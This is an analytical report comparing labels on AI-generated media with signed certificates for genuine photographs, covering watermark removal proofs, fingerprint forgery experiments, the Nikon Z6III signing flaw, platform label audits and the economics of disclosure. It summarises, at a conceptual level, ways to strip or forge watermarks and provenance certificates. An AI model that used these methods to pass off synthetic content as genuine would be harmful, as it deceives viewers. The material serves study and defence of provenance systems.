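Young and colleagues also recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators. This protects viewers from unreliable certificates, but a genuine picture from a less secure camera may look to the public as if it had no provenance.

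Defenders of certification can also point out that the people WITNESS worries about already face disbelief. Officials called real footage from Syria fake long before cameras could sign it, and a certificate would have helped at least those who could get one. This reply is strong when few recordings carry certificates, because a missing certificate should then barely change anyone's opinion of recordings without one. It weakens as that share grows, and it fails at a lower share if viewers treat a missing certificate the way participants in the imitation Twitter feed treated an "incomplete" one.

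## Removal and forgery: how each strategy is defeated

People sometimes remove or forge marks deliberately. Someone who wants viewers to take a generated picture of a flood for a photograph has to remove the label if the feed labels synthetic pictures, or obtain a certificate they aren't entitled to if it certifies authentic ones. Labelling therefore depends on marks that survive attempts to remove them, and certification depends on signing keys that stay secret.

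These jobs swap when an official wants the public to dismiss the photographer's real picture as a fake:

| Aim | Where the feed labels synthetic pictures | Where the feed certifies authentic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pass off a fake as real | Remove the label | Obtain a false certificate |
| Pass off a real picture as fake | Add a false label | Remove the certificate |

Removal is usually easier than forgery, because damaging a mark is enough to defeat it, while a forged signature has to pass an exact check. A comparison of methods by Young and colleagues rates signed manifests as resistant to forgery but not to removal. It rates hidden watermarks as able to survive platform processing but vulnerable to deliberate removal and forgery.

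Removing a certificate also achieves less than removing a label. If the official circulates an unsigned copy of the flood photograph, the photographer still has the signed original and a reason to publish it. But the labelled original of the generated flood image may exist only on the computer of the person who removed the label.

### Why a strong watermark may be impossible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without noticeably spoiling the content. They prove that no watermark is strong under these conditions:

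1. The attacker can judge whether an altered version is still as good as the original.
2. The attacker can make small random alterations, and a reasonable share of them preserve that quality.
3. A long enough series of such alterations can lead to almost any other version of equal quality, so the end point hardly depends on the starting point.
4. The detector rarely reports a mark in content that has none.

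The series of alterations therefore ends at something close to a random pick from all the acceptable versions. The watermark's secret key had no influence on that pick, so the detector should flag it about as rarely as it flags unmarked content:

P(the detector still finds the mark) ≤ *f* + δ

Here *f* is the false positive rate, and δ measures how far the result is from a truly random pick. If *f* is 1% and δ is 2%, the mark survives at most 3% of the time.

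The attacker doesn't need the key, the detector or any knowledge of how the watermark works, so keeping the detector private doesn't stop this attack. Zhang and colleagues tried it on several existing watermarks for text and images, including the green-list scheme, and removed them with only a minor loss of quality. They argue that a model weaker than the watermarked one can do the judging and altering, and that both will get easier as AI improves.

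The third condition is the hardest to verify, because nobody can list all the acceptable versions of an essay or check that small changes connect them. It may fail for a text that allows only a few wordings, although such a text has little room for a watermark anyway.

The proof also doesn't show how many alterations the attacker needs. A watermark that took hours of computing to remove from each picture could still deter someone who posts thousands. The proof doesn't cover forgery, and it doesn't rule out weaker watermarks that survive a known list of edits, such as compression and resizing.

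Attackers may not need such a general method. Young and colleagues cite research that removed watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to pictures or sound. They expect sophisticated actors to be able to remove even the best current watermarks.

### What watermarks and fingerprints survive in ordinary use

Most people who repost a picture are not trying to remove its watermark, so whether the watermark survives ordinary processing still matters. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) measured this for images, audio and video. It tested only models that anyone can download, so the results don't cover Google's SynthID.

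In one experiment, researchers watermarked a set of items, altered copies of them in dozens of ways, and tried to trace each copy by its watermark and by its fingerprint. For images, the watermark TrustMark traced 62% of the copies, a fingerprint from the image model DINOv2 traced 61%, and at least one of the two traced 69%. If their failures had been independent, the combined figure would have been about 85%, but they often failed on the same copies. Neither handled heavy cropping, large rotations, or pictures placed inside a screenshot or another photograph.

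For audio, the fingerprint Chromaprint identified 67% of the copies, while the watermark AudioSeal returned its complete ID for only 24%. Neither survived a change of pitch, tempo or speed. But in a separate test with ten milder alterations, mostly compression, AudioSeal returned its complete ID 98% of the time. A survival rate therefore depends as much on which edits are tested as on the watermark.

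For video, the watermark Video Seal passed for 92% of the copies, and adding fingerprints barely improved the result. However, this test was easier than the one for AudioSeal, which required all 16 bits to be correct. The video tester already knew which 256-bit ID to expect and only checked whether enough bits matched.

The benchmark also shows that a detector can find a mark in an unmarked image. Depending on the version, TrustMark's own detector did so for 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, counting an image if the detector found a mark in the original or in any of three lightly processed copies. The detector repairs damaged marks by looking for a valid ID close to the bits it has read, and even random bits are sometimes close to one. When Kazempourradi and colleagues instead required at least 74 of the 100 bits to match an expected ID, none of the 85 unmarked images passed. That solves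 the problem for someone checking a specific claim about a picture, but someone who comes across an unknown picture may have no ID to expect.

Kazempourradi and colleagues ran deliberate attacks only against fingerprints. An attacker with full access to the fingerprinting model could prevent a match for every image tested by changing each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. This attack worked against all the fingerprints based on general image models or on models trained to find copies.

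Forging a match was harder, but still practical for some methods. Changes of up to 4 levels made 87% of unrelated images match a chosen target under ISC21, one of the best fingerprints at surviving ordinary edits. Under PDQ, a simpler hash, even changes of up to 16 levels worked for only 6% of images. Young and colleagues rate fingerprints as resistant to forgery, and these results support that rating for PDQ but not for ISC21.

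### The Nikon Z6III

A forger can get a false certificate by making a device sign the wrong picture, without breaking the cryptography or stealing the key. Young and colleagues point out that most computers have hardware that stops thieves from copying a key, but offer very little protection against an unauthorised program that uses the key on the computer itself. Phones do better because they can report whether the expected signing software is running unmodified. In 2025, a Nikon camera used its own key to sign a picture it should not have certified.

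On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III sign pictures in C2PA's format. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators, although PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) noted that the feature was technically still in beta. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode that let the camera sign a picture that included an image from another camera with no certificate.

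Horshack later got the Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed file held an exact digital copy of the generated picture, not a photograph of a screen.

Nikon announced the service's suspension in a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). But the suspension only stopped the company from issuing new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which would remove the certificate, so anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw could stay disconnected.

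About two weeks later, Nikon told users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued since the launch. This should have made the false pictures fail, but common checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default and continued to accept the pictures. When Horshack switched the revocation check on, his pictures failed. Nikon could not fix the tools' default setting itself, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on by default.

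Honest users lost their certificates too. Nikon told them that the credentials on their pictures "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". The flaw had existed since the launch, so Nikon could not safely exempt pictures from any earlier period. The credentials on a genuine picture of a flood signed in that first week were now as invalid as those on the picture of the flying pug.

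An invalid certificate may be worse than none. When a tool checks for revocation, the genuine Nikon pictures risk the same loss of trust as the honest posts that Feng and colleagues marked "invalid".

By mid-May 2026, more than eight months after the suspension, Nikon had still not restored the service, according to RedShark News.

### Sixty combinations and two routes to confidence

Since each kind of mark can fail, Young and colleagues studied what people can conclude when a tool checks all of them together. They assume the company creates and signs the item online, in a well-protected data centre. The item gets a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, and databases link the watermark and the fingerprint to a stored copy of the manifest.

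When somebody checks the item later, the manifest can be valid, fail to match the file, or be missing. The watermark and the fingerprint can each give five results, such as "found, but the hashes do not match" or "not found". Out of the 75 ways to combine these results, Young and colleagues identify 60 that attacks and errors could produce. Only 20 of the 60 give high confidence, and they all depend on one of two routes:

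1. The file still has its manifest, the signature is valid, and the hash in the manifest matches the file.
2. The manifest is gone, but the watermark leads to the stored copy, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

The second route works for a file that has lost its manifest but has not otherwise changed. If a platform has also compressed the picture, the hash no longer matches. The watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the tool cannot confirm that the picture is exactly the one the company signed. A fingerprint match alone never gives high confidence.

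Some of the 60 combinations are much more common than others, so the 20 that give high confidence won't necessarily cover a third of pictures. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable mark until C2PA spreads.

Adding one layer can also interfere with another. In the October benchmark, embedding the TrustMark watermark changed 62% of the images enough that one standard fingerprint, the ISCC code, no longer matched the unmarked original. PDQ, another fingerprint, lost only 0.3% of its matches.

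### Making a real picture look synthetic

Young and colleagues use the term *reversal* for an attack that makes authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. Someone might try to discredit the flood photograph by making a trivial edit with an AI tool. The tool correctly records that AI changed the picture, so nobody has forged anything. But a checking service that only reads the watermark may report the whole picture as AI-generated. A service that shows the manifest's edit history lets viewers see how trivial the edit was.

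Someone could also use a generator to make a close imitation of the flood photograph, run the imitation through a detector that correctly identifies it as synthetic, and present that result as evidence against the real photograph. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original the only dependable protection against such claims.

Conversely, a forger can remove the marks from a generated picture and add a manifest, signed with a stolen certificate, stating that a camera took the picture. A checking tool can reject the picture if someone has reported the theft and the tool's list of trusted signers is up to date. Otherwise, even a tool that checks thoroughly may present it as a photograph. To make this less likely, Young and colleagues want certificates to show how secure the signing device is, which C2PA has allowed since version 2.3.

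A simpler deception is to change the date in a photograph's unsigned metadata, for example to make an old flood seem current. A checking service that displays this metadata repeats the false date, which it can avoid by showing only signed information.

Because of these scenarios, Young and colleagues advise that public checking tools show only high-confidence results. The trivial AI edit and the false date succeed when a tool reports weak evidence without its context.

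The advice suits certificates better than labels. Suppose the person at home posts the generated flood and the platform compresses it, which removes the manifest and changes the hash. The watermark may survive, as designed, but a tool that followed the advice strictly would show the public nothing. Young and colleagues do allow tools to display weaker results if the tools clearly distinguish these from high-confidence ones. That seems better than showing nothing when the watermark has a low false positive rate.

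### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

In the procedure Young and colleagues describe, a tool that finds a valid manifest with a matching hash doesn't need to look for a watermark. This is efficient if the signer told the whole truth. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the signer leaves something out.

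Nemecek and colleagues used AI to generate 500 pictures, hid a watermark in each one and signed two versions of it. The manifest on one version recorded that AI had made the picture. The other recorded only an edit in a photo program and left out the AI origin, an omission they say C2PA's specification permits. Both manifests were cryptographically intact, and signing did not affect the watermark, so the second version's manifest contradicted its watermark.

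A public site for checking Content Credentials showed the misleading version as edited by a person and did not mention AI. It did show a warning that the certificate came from an unrecognised issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. A picture signed by ordinary, trusted editing software would not trigger that warning.

Nemecek and colleagues then tested a joint check, which reads both marks and compares them. They ran it on seven sets of 500 pictures:

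- pictures without any mark
- pictures with only a watermark
- pictures with a watermark and an honest manifest
- pictures with a watermark and a misleading manifest
- three further sets with misleading manifests, after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot

The joint check classified all 3,500 pictures correctly. The watermark had 256 bits, and the check counted it as present if more than 75% of those bits were correct. Unmarked pictures averaged 50%, as expected from guessing, while no marked picture fell below 90%, even after editing. An unmarked picture would have to score eight standard deviations above the average to reach 75% by chance.

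The perfect score is therefore partly due to a strong watermark and mild edits. All the test pictures also came from the same 500 synthetic images, and none had a valid manifest without a watermark. The joint check could not distinguish a genuine signed photograph from a generated picture whose watermark someone had removed before signing it as a photograph, because both would have a valid manifest and no watermark.

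A contradiction also doesn't show which mark is wrong. Nemecek and colleagues call the combination an "authenticated fake", which was accurate in their experiment. But they also cite research in which attackers copied watermarks from one picture to another. If someone added an AI watermark to the real flood photograph and then signed the result as an ordinary edit, the joint check would label that a fake too. A public tool should therefore show that the marks conflict and let an investigator look for the original.

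Nemecek and colleagues also propose that editing programs check for a watermark before they sign a file. This would keep honest users from accidentally losing the record that a picture came from AI, but a forger could use a program that skips the check.

### Recovering from a failure

If a thief obtains the key from one camera, the issuer can revoke that camera's certificate. The owner loses the proof attached to earlier pictures, at least those that might be forgeries, but other cameras still work. Friedman gave each camera its own key in 1993 for this reason. A flaw in shared firmware does more damage because it affects every camera that runs it. Such a flaw forced Nikon to revoke all of its certificates. Even then, the false certificates stop working once the checking tools look for revocation, and cameras with corrected firmware can get new certificates.

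A watermark has no equivalent of revocation. Once someone publishes a reliable way to remove it, the method works on every picture that carries the mark, including those downloaded years ago. A list of revoked marks doesn't help once the mark is gone. The company can give new pictures a better watermark, and it may be able to improve its detector enough to find traces of the old one, but it cannot re-mark copies already in circulation. If it stored a fingerprint of each output, investigators might still trace some of those copies.

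If people learn to forge the watermark, the company can stop recognising it, so that nobody can use it to make real photographs look synthetic. But synthetic pictures that carry only that watermark then lose their label too. Nikon's users lost the proof for pictures taken over a few weeks, while a company that had kept the same watermark for years would lose the labels on all those years of pictures.

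## Signing and watermarking in use: coverage, display and errors

Most marks disappear without anyone trying to remove them. If the person at home posts the generated flood picture with its label intact, the platform may delete the label during the upload, or read it and show viewers nothing. The photographer's certificate can be lost in the same way, if the camera signed the picture at all. Companies publish counts of what they mark, which run to billions but are a poor measure of coverage. Journalists have uploaded test files to find out how many of the marks reach viewers.

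### At the source

SynthID has by far the largest published count of marked items. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* put the total at over 20 billion in November 2025. Tarre (2026), in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, put it at more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, gives Google's October figure as more than 180 billion, plus 240,000 years of audio. Google therefore marked roughly 570 million images and videos a day between May and October.

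These are Google's own counts, taken when its tools mark the files. They don't show how many of the files anyone published, or how many still had a readable watermark when someone saw them. A designer may generate fifty versions of a poster and use one. Calculating coverage would also require the total number of synthetic images and videos, including those from downloaded models, which nobody knows.

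Other companies now use SynthID. Google's public detector recognises output from OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Apple announced in September 2026 that it would add SynthID in a software update later that year. In May, a daily.dev summary of a Google announcement also listed the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as an adopter, but the detector's front page did not list ElevenLabs in October.

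Companies that have promised to mark their output don't always do so. In October 2025 the version of Sora that OpenAI offered to developers added neither a visible mark nor Content Credentials. In March 2026 Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, appeared to leave Content Credentials off the pictures and videos from its meta.ai site. It used a simpler metadata tag instead, which some platforms don't read.

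Fewer devices sign content at capture, and owners usually have to request the signature. The main exception is Google's Pixel 10, which attaches C2PA data to every photograph, 9to5Google reports. Google has also announced signed video for the Pixel 8, 9 and 10.

Capturing a Reference Image requires one of Apple's two iPhone 18 Pro models, and the owner has to switch the mode on. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* that Apple left China out at launch because of regulatory requirements and that the phones cannot capture reference images in the EU. People there can still develop and view them.

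Sony charges for signing. Until 2 December 2026 it offered its system only to news organisations, which had used it since field trials in 2023. Individuals can now buy it for ten camera models, according to Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. The licence that lets the camera sign still pictures costs $24.99 a year. To publish the results as web reports, photographers also need a Camera Verify plan:

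| Plan | Price per month | Monthly credits for reports |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 1 |
| Basic | $7.99 | 30 |
| Advanced | $19.99 | 100 |

Sony adds 30 credits in the first month of the free plan. The Basic plan and the licence together cost about $121 a year before tax. That is a small expense for a professional, but few people will pay it to sign holiday pictures. Video verification, which Sony added in March 2026, is still available only to news organisations.

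Leica builds signing into several camera models, and Canon launched a signing service for news organisations in May 2026. Nikon's service remains suspended. Fujifilm and Panasonic support the C2PA standard but have not released a signing product.

The share of photographs that are signed is almost certainly low, because most phones and cameras in use cannot sign anything. Without a count, it's impossible to say whether the share is nearer 0.1% or 5%. Google's announcements give figures for watermarked files and user checks but not for signed Pixel photographs, and neither Sony's product page nor the launch coverage of Apple's mode says how many photographs have been signed.

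### In transit

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports a simple test of whether Content Credentials survive posting to social media. In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora and confirmed that its Content Credentials manifest named OpenAI and stated that AI had created the video. They then posted it to eight major social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the manifest, so no viewer could inspect it.

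This was one video clip from one generator, and Meta and Pinterest had promised to use the standard only for pictures. But eight failures out of eight are hard to attribute to chance, particularly because TikTok and LinkedIn had said the year before that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video.

A platform can keep the information in a manifest without keeping the manifest itself, by reading it during upload and adding its own label to the post. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Without the manifest, viewers can't check its signature and have to trust the platform's label or the absence of one.

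By March 2026 more platforms were turning metadata into labels, but they did not all read the same kind. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for news media, explains the mismatch in an analysis of Indicator's second audit. OpenAI and Google put the statement "AI made this" inside a C2PA manifest. Meta used the same wording but put it in an ordinary, unsigned photo metadata field, which IPTC (2026) maintains. These three platforms differed in what they looked for:

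| Platform | C2PA manifest | IPTC field |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Read it | Ignored it |
| Pinterest | Read OpenAI's but missed Google's | Read it |
| Instagram | Apparently ignored it | Read it |

Pinterest missed Google's manifests because Google and OpenAI follow different versions of the C2PA specification, and Google's has a more complex structure. YouTube and TikTok did not detect Meta's field. A picture from Meta's generator could therefore carry a label on Instagram and lose it on LinkedIn, even though nobody had edited the file. IPTC recommends that generators write the statement in both the manifest and the field, which would be a simple fix.

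The same gap affects the flood photographer. A camera stores its certificate in a C2PA manifest, so a platform that ignores or strips the manifests on AI-generated images will presumably do the same to those on photographs, though none of the published tests included uploading a signed photograph.

Sony's web reports avoid the problem because the evidence stays on Sony's server and the photographer posts a link to it. This works on any platform that allows links, as long as viewers click the link and people who repost the picture include it.

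A watermark can survive an upload that destroys a manifest, but somebody still has to run the detector. *Google adds AI creation disclosure for ads* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Google uses SynthID in its own advertising business to detect and label AI material automatically. The pattern of hits and misses on LinkedIn, Pinterest and Instagram in March closely followed the metadata, which suggests that those platforms were not reading the watermarks in Google's pictures.

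### On the viewer's screen

Indicator ran its first audit in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label output from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

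In Indicator's repeat test, published in March 2026, a reporter used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI to make more than 200 pictures and videos, then posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table applies the new rates to the earlier feed of 1,000 images, 30% of them synthetic.

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled | Synthetic share of unlabelled images at that rate |
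|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | 12% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 18% |
| TikTok | About a third | 22% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 27% |

On Instagram, a missing label was very weak evidence that a post was not AI-generated. On LinkedIn, it helped rule out only some generators, because LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but missed Meta's output. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's and Meta's output but missed Google's. If each company supplied about a third of the test posts, both platforms would score 67%, which is what Indicator found.

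An AI picture's chance of getting a label was close to 100% for some generators and close to zero for others, so a different mix of generators would have changed the 67% score. Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected the chance.

These rates are also close to a best case, because all the test posts came from three large companies that mark their output, and the reporter was not trying to hide anything. A feed also contains unwatermarked pictures from downloaded models, and a platform that relies on marks cannot label them.

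AI Forensics, a European organisation that investigates online platforms, studied posts made by other people. Among top search results containing AI imagery, about half on TikTok had a label. On Instagram, three of 13 did (23%), a sample far too small for a reliable rate. Studying real posts avoids the artificial mix of a test upload, but researchers can count only the synthetic images they recognise. If both researchers and platforms miss the most convincing ones, the true labelling rate is lower than the measured one.

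A post can also count as labelled when hardly anyone would see the label. In the Washington Post test, only YouTube disclosed anything about the clip, and it put the notice in the description, which viewers have to open. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. AI Forensics found creators' disclosures on TikTok buried in long lists of hashtags.

Several platforms have changed their rules since the March audit. X began testing automatic detection and tagging of AI posts in November (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Hutchinson also notes that Meta's stricter rules of 2 December put more of the work on creators. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook will limit the reach of unlabelled AI content.

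It is too early to audit these changes. The threat of lower reach may prompt forgetful creators to label their AI pictures. But Facebook can limit an unlabelled post only if it detects that AI made it, and Instagram was very bad at detecting this in March.

Because every test post was synthetic, the audits also show only how often platforms miss AI content, not how often they label genuine photographs as AI. AI Directory notes that both Meta and YouTube have made this mistake, but nobody has published a rate. A platform could score 100% in Indicator's audit by labelling everything it hosts. A fairer test would include ordinary and signed photographs alongside the synthetic posts, which would also show whether platforms display a camera's certificate.

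So far, companies have mostly announced plans to display certificates. In May, Google announced that Meta planned to label camera-captured photographs on Instagram. Google Photos labels a default Pixel 10 picture "Media captured with a camera" and, according to Google, labels a picture altered with a tool such as Magic Eraser "Edited with AI tools". If another company's app records an edit without stating whether it used AI, the label is "May have been edited by AI tools". These labels are more informative than a yes-or-no label, but they help people browsing their own photo library more than people scrolling through a social feed.

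### When somebody checks

Viewers who see no label can check for a watermark themselves. In early October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector, which it had tested with journalists and researchers since 2025, to anyone who signs in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that users upload a picture, video or sound file and learn whether the detector found a watermark. For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry one. Daily limits and a ban on automated bulk checks make it a tool for examining single items.

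According to its own page, the detector is "not a general AI detector". If it finds no watermark, a camera may have taken the picture, another company's generator may have made it, or heavy editing may have damaged the watermark. A positive result doesn't show whether AI made the picture or only edited it.

Google acknowledges that in very rare cases the detector reports a watermark in a file that never had one, but Rijo found no accuracy rates in the portal's documentation. Google may have set the public detector to a false positive rate below the 0.1% in its 2025 tests, but users can't tell whether it did.

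Google counted 50 million uses of SynthID checks by May 2026, an average of about 280,000 a day since the checks became available in the Gemini app in November 2025. By October 2026, the checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome were handling over a million requests a day.

Google's verification tool is heavily used, but Google marks several hundred new images and videos for each check. The comparison is rough, since most generated files probably never circulate and people also check files that Google's tools did not make. It still shows that individual checks cannot replace labels in the feed. Checks are more useful when a journalist finds that a widely shared picture is synthetic and reports it.

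OpenAI launched its own checker in May 2026. It looks for C2PA manifests and SynthID watermarks, but only those from OpenAI's tools. OpenAI lists images, audio files and PDFs as supported. When the checker finds neither a manifest nor a watermark, it does not report whether OpenAI's tools made the file. Since July, developers have been able to build the same check into their own products, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI publishes no usage figures for the checker.

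The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, reviewed the public detectors in summer 2026. EBU (2026) reports that journalists were uploading screenshots of suspicious OpenAI videos because the checker did not accept video. It also cites a July Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own pictures after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Missing cropped pictures is a serious weakness, because cropping is among the most common changes people make to a picture before reposting it.

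The EBU found that Google's detector missed an image generated by Google's AI after someone had photographed it on a screen. One failure doesn't establish how often this happens. But if a forger used a signing camera to photograph a generated image of a flood on a monitor, the new photo might carry a signature and no detectable watermark.

In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS surveyed 13 large providers of AI generators, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Midjourney. They found no dedicated public detection tool at seven of them, although new laws in California and the EU appeared to require one. They ran 243 tests, and only one company's detector recognised every picture from its own generator.

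Each company's checker mainly tests whether that company's tools made a picture, so someone who doesn't know a picture's source has to try several. Google's detector reduces the work by covering four companies. Any tool that follows the C2PA standard can check a signed photograph's manifest, whichever manufacturer made the camera, provided the manifest is still there.

### Where each strategy loses its coverage

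| Stage | Labels on synthetic media | Certificates on captured media |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Over 180 billion images and videos with SynthID (Google's count) | Default on the Pixel 10, optional or paid on other devices; no published count |
| Upload | Watermarks can survive; eight of eight platforms removed a manifest in 2025 (outside test) | Manifests face the same risk; no test with a signed photograph |
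| Display | 14% to 67% of test posts labelled in March 2026 (outside audit) | No measurement |
| Checking | Over a million SynthID checks a day (Google's count) | No published count |

Losses at successive stages compound. If generators mark 80% of the synthetic images that people post, and a platform labels 67% of the marked ones, then 0.80 × 0.67, or about 54%, of the synthetic images are labelled. At the labelling rate Indicator measured on Instagram, the share would be 11%. If cameras sign 5% of photographs, a platform that displays every certificate can cover at most 5% of photographs.

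For output from the big AI companies, labels therefore lose most of their coverage between the file and the viewer's screen, because the platform doesn't read the mark or doesn't show it. For pictures generated to deceive, the larger loss is probably at the source, because a deceiver can choose a tool that adds no mark. The audits cannot measure that loss because they tested only tools from companies that had promised to mark their output.

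Most photographs are not signed when they are taken, and the few certificates that exist may be lost when the photographs are uploaded. With a software update, LinkedIn could start reading Meta's tag and Instagram could start reading C2PA manifests. Getting most photographs signed will take longer, because people must first replace their phones and the makers of cheaper models must decide to sign by default.

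## Who has a reason to mark, and what the law requires

Phone makers will sign photographs by default, and platforms will show the certificates, only if they gain from it or the law requires it. The same is true of labels on synthetic media, but the people whose pictures most need a label have the least to gain from one. Economists' theory of voluntary proof therefore fits certificates much better than labels.

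### The disclosure argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers of good products will prove their quality even if no law requires it. Suppose ten people are selling used cars worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000, and each can show buyers a free inspection report that nobody can fake. For a car without a report, buyers offer the average value, $5,500, so the owner of the $10,000 car shows the report. The other nine cars are worth $5,000 on average, so the owner of the $9,000 car does better by showing a report too. This continues until only the owner of the $1,000 car has no reason to show one, and buyers can then work out that car's value from the missing report.

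Photographs need only one step, because a picture is either genuine or synthetic. If every photographer can certify for free and viewers doubt uncertified pictures, all the genuine pictures get certificates and viewers can conclude that the rest are synthetic. The argument has six premises, and photographs meet some of them better than others:

1. *Nobody can fake the proof.* This is largely true of a signature from protected hardware, apart from failures such as the Nikon flaw and photographs of screens.
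2. *The proof costs almost nothing.* This is true for someone who already owns a Pixel 10. Sony charges a yearly fee, and most people would have to buy a new phone.
3. *Everyone with a genuine item can prove it.* This is false, because most cameras in use cannot sign. If buyers knew that few garages offered inspections, a missing report would barely lower a car's price.
4. *The proof reaches the audience.* It often doesn't, since platforms remove manifests.
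5. *The audience notices when proof is missing, and doubts the item.* People in experiments reacted strongly to a notice that provenance was "incomplete", but a blank space is easy to overlook.
6. *The owner wants strangers to believe the item.* A news photographer does, but someone sending holiday pictures to friends has nothing to prove.

Susser and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI labels stored in metadata. Deleting such a label stops being worthwhile only if viewers suspect any file without metadata, and that suspicion is reasonable only if genuine files carry metadata too.

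### What a mark is worth

The feed of 1,000 images, 300 of them synthetic, gives a rough value for each choice. These figures assume viewers know the coverage, reason correctly and fully believe any valid mark. When 5% of genuine images have certificates, an uncertified image is genuine 69% of the time, so a certificate raises a viewer's confidence that an image is genuine by 31 percentage points. When 95% have certificates, an uncertified image is genuine 10% of the time, so a certificate raises that confidence by 90 points.

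The same method gives a deceiver's gain from avoiding a label. Nobody takes a labelled picture for a photograph, while viewers believe an unlabelled one to the extent that unlabelled images are usually genuine. If *c* is the coverage, the two gains are:

gain from a certificate = 300 / (300 + 700(1 − *c*))

gain from avoiding a label = 700 / (700 + 300(1 − *c*))

| Coverage | Gain from certifying a genuine image | Gain from avoiding a label on a synthetic image |
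|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 points | 71 points |
| 50% | 46 points | 82 points |
| 70% | 59 points | 89 points |
| 95% | 90 points | 98 points |

Certification therefore becomes more valuable to each photographer as it spreads, but adoption starts slowly. Suppose a signing camera is worth the money and trouble only if it adds at least 40 points. At 5% coverage the gain is too small, so the photographer doesn't adopt one. The gain reaches 40 points at about 36% coverage, and after that each photographer who joins gives the others more reason to do the same. If most photographers need a similar gain, certification could stay at 5% for years unless a large customer, a default setting or a law pushes coverage past about 36%.

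Photographers as a group might even prefer it to stay there. Before anyone certifies, viewers give each picture a 70% chance of being genuine. Universal certification raises this to 100%, so each photographer gains 30 points but bears a cost equivalent to 40. At high coverage, a photographer gains 90 points by certifying, mostly because viewers have become suspicious of uncertified pictures. Viewers benefit a great deal from certification but don't pay for the cameras.

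At 5% coverage, a deceiver already gains 71 points by avoiding a label, and that gain grows as other people's labels make unlabelled pictures more believable. High coverage also gives people a reason to forge certificates, because a false certificate adds the same 31 or 90 points as a real one. But a forger needs a signing key or a way to trick a camera, while a deceiver can avoid a label just by using software that doesn't add one.

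Real viewers react less sharply than this. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, normal provenance raised trust in honest items only slightly. The early gain from certifying is therefore probably well below 31 points, which would make the slow start even slower.

### What each party gains and pays

News agencies have the clearest reason to certify. They sell pictures that readers need to be able to believe, and they take thousands with a limited number of cameras, so the cost per picture is small. But they have to edit every picture with tools that preserve the manifest, and once an agency signs most of its work, readers may doubt the bystander videos it publishes without a signature.

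The disclosure argument can hold almost as written in insurance. If a homeowner claims for a flooded kitchen, the insurer can pay quickly if the photograph is signed and send an assessor if it isn't. It can supply the capture app and receive the file directly, so no platform strips the manifest, and its staff will notice when a signature is missing. The insurer saves on visits and fraud, though it may lose money if someone photographs a fake image on a screen. Honest claimants whose phones can't run the app have to wait longer.

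Signing helps camera makers sell cameras, but it adds a cost to every device. They need protected hardware and a system for issuing certificates, and a flaw can force them to revoke those certificates publicly, as Nikon had to. Sony recovers some of the cost from professional users. A maker of cheap phones has less reason to add signing while few viewers ever see a certificate, because its customers would pay for a feature that mostly benefits other people.

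AI companies have mixed motives for marking their output. Fábrega and colleagues think marking is unlikely to be in the companies' business interest, because it may discourage people from using their tools. They cite reports that OpenAI left watermarks out of ChatGPT in 2024 partly because usage might fall. A student who wants an essay written can switch to a competitor that doesn't mark its text, so the first company to mark risks losing customers. OpenAI's plans for textGrain fit this explanation, because it is on by default only in the EU, where the law requires a mark.

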